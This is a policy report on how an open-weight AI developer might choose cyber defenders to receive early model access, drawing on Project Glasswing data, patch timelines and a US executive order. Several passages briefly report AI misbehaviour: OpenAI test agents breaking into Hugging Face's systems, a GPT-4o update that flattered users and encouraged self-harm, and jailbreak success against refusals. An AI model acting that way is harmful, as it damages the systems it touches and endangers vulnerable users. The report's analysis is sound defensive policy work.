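# Choosing which defenders receive AI model weights before public release

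## What early access to model weights means and who controls it today

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, customers send requests and receive answers, and the developer can cut a customer off. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

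Some recent models are good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both people who repair systems and people who break into them. One proposed safeguard for open-weight models is for the developer to delay posting the weights and first let a limited set of defenders use the model, so that they can find and fix weaknesses while attackers still lack it. Defenders are organizations that protect their own or other people's computer systems. The delay is called the early-access window, and the organizations chosen to get access during it are called recipients.

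### Why publishing weights is final

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what changes once weights are public. Users can alter the model in ways its developer never intended. For example, they can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples, and then share the altered copy. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and money than training a model from scratch. Users can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer has no record of what they do with it.

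Most importantly, the developer cannot take the weights back. A site such as Hugging Face, where many developers post their models, can delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can share them elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive takedown requests. NTIA noted that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal demands can have some effect. That may hinder some users of a published model, but it does not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

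On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two hosted Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would not have removed copies people had already downloaded.

In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. That finding is now out of date. The agency listed automated discovery of software flaws among the dangers that might later justify action, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had striking abilities of that kind. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August 2026 that open-weight models did not yet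 match the top US products. Fortune (2026) described the Chinese ones as uncomfortably close.

### How the window works

In outline, a window has four steps:

1. The developer finishes the model and settles on the version it means to publish.
2. The developer admits the chosen defenders, who turn the model on their own software and systems.
3. The defenders confirm the flaws they find, write fixes and get those fixes installed.
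4. The developer publishes the weights, and attackers have the model too.

Early access gives defenders a head start, which is the time between their first use of the model and attackers' first use of that model or an equally capable one. The head start can be much shorter than the early-access window. If a rival publishes an equally strong model in the second week of a six-week window, the last four weeks are worth little. A leak has the same effect, whether it exposes the weights, a login to the model or a list of flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. Slow repair can also waste the head start, because a fix doesn't protect a system until it is installed.

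"Early access to weights" can mean either using a model remotely or receiving the weights before they are published. A developer that intends to publish in six weeks can host the model until then and let recipients use it remotely, as one step in a staged release that gradually widens access. Sending the weights to even one recipient takes the irreversible step early, because the developer then depends on that recipient's security as well as its own.

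### The precedent of coordinated disclosure

Giving defenders early access to model weights borrows from coordinated disclosure, an established practice in computer security. Its purpose is to let those who can repair a flaw learn of it before those who would exploit it. Someone who discovers a flaw in software tells its maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two publish the fix and the details together. The discoverer usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely. If several companies use the same faulty component in their products, the discoverer or a coordinating body may tell all of them under a shared promise of secrecy.

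Early access to a model extends the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, but the analogy is weak in at least two places. When a flaw affects one product, the product's maker is the obvious first recipient, but a model that finds flaws in every kind of software has no such recipient, so its developer has to draw up a list. A disclosed flaw also loses most of its value to attackers once users install the fix, whereas a published model keeps finding new flaws for as long as anyone runs it. Coordinated disclosure therefore supports the general case for telling repairers first, but it is much less help in deciding how long an early access window should last or how many recipients it should have.

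The other body of experience comes from early access to closed models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected partners early use of Mythos. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic could keep the model closed indefinitely, while an open-weight developer plans to release the weights and will lose control of them when it does.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government's formal position on early access dates from June 2, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. A model that crosses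 a threshold on the test is a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to select those partners, which are organizations outside government that get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

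The 30 days count back from release to the trusted partners, not to the public, though news reports often shorten the provision to "30 days before release". The order thus implies three phases, in which the government gets the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. The middle phase is the early-access window. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for it and gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general purpose of protecting infrastructure.

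Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Posting weights is a form of publication, so officials cannot cite section 3 as authority to delay it. The clause does not ban licensing, however, and leaves open whether another law could authorize it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that a mandatory scheme would need either an existing statute, which Trump did not invoke in the order, or a new one from Congress.

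Section 2(d) is the part of the order that most resembles coordinated disclosure. It calls for a clearinghouse, run in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and organize the distribution of patches. The White House launched it in mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Section 2(d) doesn't limit the clearinghouse to flaws found with closed models, so the text appears to allow defenders testing a forthcoming open-weight model to send their findings there.

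### The unpublished framework and its gap

Officials finished the framework by August 1, 2026, and presented it to staff from selected AI companies in meetings on August 4, but have not published it. Outsiders know about its contents from people who attended the meetings or heard about them, almost all of whom spoke anonymously.

The order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber ability, regardless of whether its weights are open. But the framework, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Three people told Dahlkamp and colleagues that the vetting policy would not apply to open-weight models. In the Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reported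 a slightly narrower exemption, for open models made by US companies. Several newsrooms reported the exemption, so it is fairly certain, but its exact wording is unclear. Fortune found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The difference in wording hardly matters for Chinese developers, because a voluntary arrangement depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two advanced Chinese open models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

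The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reports that officials told AI companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to these models. About a week later, a White House official went further in an interview with WIRED. According to a Chinese summary of that interview, 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), the official expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they reached the level of Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials were apparently torn between two concerns. If only closed models carry a government seal of approval, business customers may shy away from open ones, giving US companies less reason to build them. But a test lasting up to 30 days could also slow those companies down.

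No such extension had been reported by early November 2026, although a change to a secret document might go unreported. Attempts to get the text released have failed so far. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it, and that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

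### Who decides, in practice

The developer of an open-weight model decides whether to give anyone the weights before public release, who receives them, and whether to disclose the recipients.

The main objection is that the arrangement is less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. Its best evidence is OpenAI's June 26 statement that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose participation OpenAI had disclosed to the government. Two people familiar with the matter also told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organizations get the newest models, which the companies used to decide themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases.

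All of this concerns closed models, but an open-weight developer in the United States could face similar pressure in the weeks before publication. That pressure would have little legal backing. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called export-control law a strained fit for the government's action against Anthropic, and noted that in May 2025 the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. But the government can apply informal pressure without such a category, and Ramkumar reported that industry executives thought it risky to bypass even the voluntary review. So the choice belongs to the developer, though a US developer may not feel entirely free in making it. A developer in China has no comparable reason to consult the US government.

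### The candidates and the tests

The obvious candidates for early access are makers of widely used software and security firms that protect many customers. Federal agencies are also candidates, and under the order they help choose the recipients. Other candidates are operators of infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and banks. In section 2(c) of the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which members warn each other of threats. An ISAC might receive access on behalf of members that could not use it alone. Allied governments are candidates too, but in August it was unclear whether any of them qualified as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under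 wraps* (2026).

Four tests apply to each candidate:

- Defensive benefit is the harm that the candidate's work during the window would prevent. A company whose code runs on a billion devices can protect all of them with one patch, while a single utility protects its own customers.
- Added leak risk is the extra chance that the weights, the access or the unfixed flaws get out because this candidate is on the list. It depends on the candidate's security and staff, and on whether it holds the weights or only uses a hosted copy.
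- Fairness to competitors matters because a capable model is useful for much besides defense. A security firm with six weeks' private use of one can improve its products while its rivals wait.
- Capacity to use the access means having people who can run the model, tell real flaws from false alarms and get repairs made before the window closes.

The tests often conflict. A large cloud provider does well on benefit and capacity, but including it harms competitors the most, for much the same reasons. It is a typical keystone defender, meaning that many other organizations depend on it and it has the skill to use a powerful model immediately. A rural hospital raises few competition concerns and has a great deal to protect, but it may have no staff who can act on what the model finds. Such a low-maturity critical actor might benefit more from a finished patch than from access to the model.

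## Working out whether defenders would gain a head start

Before it picks any recipients, the developer needs to estimate the head start, because without one early access isn't worth arranging. The head start ends on the earliest of three dates:

- the day the developer publishes the weights
- the day the weights, or a working login to the model, leak
- the day attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere

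Defenders' head start runs from the day they begin work with the model until the weights are publicly released, the weights leak, or attackers get an equally capable model, whichever happens first. "Equally capable" here means equally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If attackers already have such a model, defenders get no head start. If a list of unfixed flaws leaks, the head start ends only for the flaws on that list.

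### Two worked cases

Suppose that in July 2026 a developer had finished an open-weight model about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The Chinese company Z.ai had released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Attackers could already download GLM-5.2, so E is 0 and defenders would get no head start, however long the developer waited. Defenders with early access might still find a few flaws that GLM-5.2 would miss, since two models with equal scores don't find exactly the same things, but that is a weak reason to make every legitimate user wait.

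Now suppose attackers will have no equal model for 90 days. The 90 days are a ceiling, and how much of it defenders get depends on the other two dates:

| Planned release of weights | Leak | Equal model available | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | None | Day 90 | 30 days |
| Day 30 | Day 12 | Day 90 | 12 days |
| Day 90 | None | Day 90 | 90 days |
| Day 120 | None | Day 90 | 90 days |

The developer chooses how long defenders have the weights before public release, but it has to guess when a rival will publish an equal model. If it thinks the rival will publish on either day 45 or day 90, with equal probability, a 90-day window gives defenders an expected head start of 67.5 days, while a 30-day window gives them the full 30. A wrong forecast can therefore take more days from a long window than from a short one.

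### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most detailed cyber estimate is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It gave the simulated attacks less weight because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had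 no active defenders.

A newer estimate, from October 2026, is at the upper end of that range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that measure, matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. General scores are a poor substitute for cyber scores, so the 93 days is not a reliable estimate of the lag in hacking ability.

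An average lag may also mislead after a sudden jump in capability. AISI saw one in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos ever had much of a lead, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he called the belief that it finds flaws better than other models "just not true". AISI's test results count against his view, at least for carrying out whole attacks.

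All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they don't directly measure the head start an open-weight developer could give defenders. A developer about to publish the best open-weight model needs to know how far it is ahead of whatever attackers can get, including other open-weight models. That lead could be only weeks, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within about a month of each other.

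Attackers may also get some use out of closed models by tricking them into answering forbidden requests. In OpenAI's own tests of such tricks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden cyber requests and its successor Astra refused 91.5%. A closed model with weak safeguards is partly available to attackers, so E is not an exact date.

AISI calls the lag between closed and open-weight models preparation time, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before open-weight models catch up. A company that has used Mythos since April gains little from early access to an open-weight model that is no better, so most of the added benefit would go to defenders who never got the closed model.

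### Project Glasswing

The best evidence of what defenders achieve with a head start comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. It gave about 50 organizations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the participants.

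On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including operators in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Glasswing partners had hosted access, and Anthropic kept the weights. The project is therefore good evidence of how fast defenders can work with a powerful model, but not of how safely they would store a copy of one.

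Partners mostly searched their own code. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws its partners had fixed. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't count the fixes when Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own products.

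Anthropic publishes much fuller figures for its own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on November 2:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
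| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. That rate makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because it counts flaws that someone else had already reported and others that maintainers may decide aren't worth fixing.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is the project's most persistent critic. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He had noticed the same mismatch in September, when Anthropic's summary gave 421 patches and its ledger 202. Cornelißen compared the November critique with Anthropic's data and thought it was partly right and partly based on a misreading. On either count, maintainers had patched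 no more than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Garrity also questions how dangerous the flaws were. He found 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws that credit Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. That could mean the flaws were minor or that defenders fixed the serious ones in time, and the count is consistent with both. His complaint about severity ratings is better supported. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

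### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A flaw remains useful to attackers until defenders have found and confirmed it, then written, distributed and installed a fix. How much protection a head start provides depends on how long each of these steps takes.

Finding flaws is now the fast step. Anthropic's list of candidate flaws grew by about 11,800 between early September and November 2. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

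Confirming flaws is much slower than finding them. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report the maintainer can use. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 8, 2026) said that the company had found more than 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic doesn't publish an average time per flaw, but its totals allow a rough estimate. If the outside firms did all their reviewing after the April launch, they reviewed about 30 findings a day. At that rate, the backlog would take them around two and a half years, even leaving out the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers.

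Sending findings unreviewed shifts the work of reviewing them to the maintainer. Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

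Anthropic said in May that writing a fix for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average. That average probably covers only finished patches, which would leave out the slow cases. Later totals suggest there are many. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic had sent most of that early batch unreviewed, so some of the reported flaws never needed a patch, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

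Distributing a fix creates its own risk, because open-source projects often post corrected code publicly before the updated program reaches users. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. There are few measurements of the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, but Lee's result means that even a short gap can be dangerous.

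Installation is often the longest wait. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to research by the ratings company Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. In any month, close to 40% of organizations had a known exploited flaw that had stayed open for more than 45 days, according to Moody's figures in SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. Small operators tend to have the most trouble.

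Attackers move faster than defenders. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream said his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites an estimate by Google's security researchers that in 2025 the average exploit came seven days before the patch.

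Suppose a recipient of the model with a 90-day lead finds a flaw on day 0, takes a week to confirm it (optimistic for a busy project), and finishes the fix two weeks later, on day 21. Customers then have nine days to install the fix if the developer publishes the weights on day 30, or 69 days if it waits the full 90. Even 69 days is less than the three months that Moody's found typical. A company that runs the software on its own servers can install the fix itself and be protected from the flaw soon after day 21.

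So the limiting step depends on who receives access. For volunteer-run open-source projects, it is confirming and fixing flaws. For products that thousands of customers must update, it is getting the fixes installed. Organizations that control every step do best. Anthropic reported in May that companies using its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code.

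In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) similarly argued that restricted access in general gives defenders time, but that the time is wasted unless someone also decides which defenders need help first, builds tools they can use and gets those tools to them. The Glasswing figures support this argument. Giving more organizations the ability to find flaws would lengthen the backlog unless they also brought people to clear it.

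### OpenAI's staged release of Astra

OpenAI instead released Astra widely but restricted its strongest cyber abilities. In early August 2026, the company delayed the release, saying it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Days later, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an existing model (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

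On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the first the company had given. Under OpenAI's definition, the rating means that a suitably equipped Astra can find new flaws in many hardened systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally soon afterward. A small group of testers would get it first for advanced cyber work, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue access program.

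The results in the announcement come from OpenAI's own evaluations. In one, Astra had to exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. In another, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. These tests show that Astra is powerful, but the announcement adds little to the Glasswing evidence on whether a head start helps defenders, because OpenAI wrote it before the wider release and gave no count of flaws that outside defenders had found or fixed.

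An open-weight developer couldn't copy this arrangement, because it depends on refusals and monitoring that only work while the developer hosts the model. To restrict access to an open-weight model's cyber abilities, the developer has to withhold the whole model.

### Does broad release itself favor defenders?

An early-access window makes sense only if attackers would gain more than defenders when both get the model at the same time. Many technology companies lean toward the view that attackers would not. On July 24, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many others signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Several Glasswing partners signed it, including Cisco and CrowdStrike.

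The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once they are public. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that open-weight models let many teams look for flaws and fix them. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders can't easily see when those models fail or are breached.

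Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and agreed with the letter on competition and customer control. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was biology, where an attacker might quickly make a virus that takes years to defend against. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, so that each could be judged on evidence.

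Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories build on open-weight models or sell the computing power to run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders can use a new model to protect systems as quickly as attackers can use it to attack them.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Experts who spoke to Axios in July expected AI to favor defenders in the long run, but only after two or three years in which attackers automate first.

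Events in the autumn can support either view. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that AI's cyber risks began to materialize with a burst of critical flaw disclosures in October. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", since more people were patching.

For software, the patching record supports Amodei's doubt in the short run. In measured cases, attackers have built the one working exploit they need within hours, while the thousands of separate organizations that must install a fix have taken months. The letter's argument is strongest for defenders whom closed developers have left out. It is compatible with a short early-access window, because those defenders get the model when the window closes. It would be a decisive objection to a long window if the chosen recipients had run out of flaws they could fix while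 everyone else was still waiting.

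## Choosing between the weights, hosted use and findings

A developer can help a defender during the early-access window without sending it the weights. It can offer any of five things:

- a copy of the weights, which the recipient runs on its own or rented computers
- use inside a secure facility, where the recipient's staff work with the model on machines that stop them from taking the weights away
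- hosted fine-tuning, in which the recipient supplies training examples and the developer's computers produce and keep an adapted version of the model
- hosted use, the form of access that Project Glasswing partners had
- findings, meaning the flaws and fixes that other recipients have found with the model

| Form of access | Defensive work it allows | What the developer can log or withdraw | What the recipient needs | What a leak releases |
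|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Anything the model can do, offline and with any modification | Nothing, once the copy arrives | A server with eight or more data-center chips, owned or rented | The model, permanently |
| Secure facility | Searching secret code, studying the model's internals | Every session; the operator can end access | Little, unless the facility is at the recipient's own site | Findings and notes, or the weights if the controls fail |
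| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapting the model to particular software or to spotting attacks | Training data, requests and answers; access can end at once | Training examples and staff who can tune a model | A login, perhaps to a version with no refusals, until the developer cuts it off |
| Hosted use | Searching code, testing fixes, analyzing attacks | Requests and answers; access can end at once | Ordinary computers and a place to test | A login until the developer cuts it off, uploaded code, unfixed flaws |
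| Findings | Installing fixes, watching for attacks on known flaws | Who received which report; nobody can recall the knowledge | Staff who can install fixes | The unfixed flaws, until users patch them |

### Control and cost

A developer that hosts its model can identify users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). It can also replace a faulty version, which it can't do with copies on other people's machines. For example, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

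Hosted use has its own security risks. Attackers can steal logins, and recipients have to trust the developer with whatever they upload. The logs that help the developer catch misuse also contain many recipients' code and details of their unfixed flaws, so a break-in at the developer could expose more than a break-in at any single recipient.

The most systematic comparison of these risks concerns outside evaluators of closed models, so it applies here only by analogy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access adds to each type of risk, drawing on workshops at RUSI, a British defense think tank, with funding from Google. Permission to read a model's internals, including its weights, is rated high for both theft and accidental exposure. Permission to send queries is rated medium for theft, because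 someone could train an imitation on the answers, and low for accidental exposure.

Test results were among the least risky things to share overall, but they rated high for accidental exposure. The same is probably true of findings, since a list of unfixed flaws is small and easy to forward. Permission to alter the model received the highest risk rating, partly because of a fear that an evaluator will tamper with a model other people rely on. Hosted fine-tuning avoids that risk if each recipient's adapted version stays separate.

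Running a copy of the weights also requires expensive equipment. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, costing about $200,000, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. They estimated that the chips for DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, would cost $256,000 or more. Neither figure includes the servers that hold the chips. Renting is cheaper for a few weeks, but it puts the copy on a cloud provider's machines, so the provider's security matters too.

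### Two plans for opening a model by degrees

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is a 2026 proposal from the company that makes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It combines several of these forms in a staged release:

1. Selected defenders get hosted use, so that they can find weaknesses and patch their systems.
2. Vetted defenders get hosted fine-tuning, through a service such as the company's own Tinker, to build tools that detect and block attacks.
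3. Vetted safety researchers get to examine the model's internals.
4. The public gets hosted use under monitoring, which shows the developer how people misuse the model while it can still intervene.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

The sequence isn't fixed, and a model doesn't have to reach the last stage. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Thinking Machines also wants developers to move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date.

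In the fourth stage, anyone can use the hosted model, including attackers, and only refusals and monitoring limit what attackers can do with it. A developer that wants to preserve defenders' head start should keep this stage short and shouldn't count all of it as time gained.

Thinking Machines says its open questions include what evidence should move a model to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should pause progress and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework.

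Its experience with Inkling leaves these questions open. Four outside organizations tested the model early, and the company trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests. The company decided that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk because equally capable models were already available to download. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model more capable than those already available.

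*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes sorting models into tiers. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as dbGaP and UK Biobank give approved scientists access to genetic and health data. Other users could run the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps its weights out of reach. The developer would not release a model that was too dangerous for any tier.

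Özcan and colleagues do not specify what test results would move a model from one tier of their scheme to another. They want government AI safety institutes to develop these thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest that developers could present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

It is also unclear how a developer would stop an approved researcher from passing on downloaded weights. Özcan and colleagues themselves doubt that license terms do much, citing reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the license. The credentials they describe are meant for researchers, so a developer would need different ones for a software maker or a power company.

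Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among the field's open technical problems, so neither plan is likely to get precise thresholds soon. The decision about an early-access window is narrower, though, and two facts bear directly on it: whether defenders still have a head start, and how many serious flaws recipients have found but not yet fixed. If defenders are still ahead and the number of unfixed flaws is falling, extending the window a little is probably worthwhile.

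### What holding a copy demands of a recipient

The usual scale for judging whether an organization can protect weights comes from the US research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on whoever holds the weights |
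|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive use, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and dishonest insiders | Dedicated machines, software that hinders copying, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
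| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote mainly for developers that keep their weights closed, but it also considered on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model. Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes targeting extra copies that are less secure. The recipient's security should therefore be at least as strong as the developer's before the early-access window opens. An organization can't build an insider-threat program in six weeks, and RAND expected some of the higher-level measures to take years. In 2024 it considered SL5, its highest security level, impossible to achieve.

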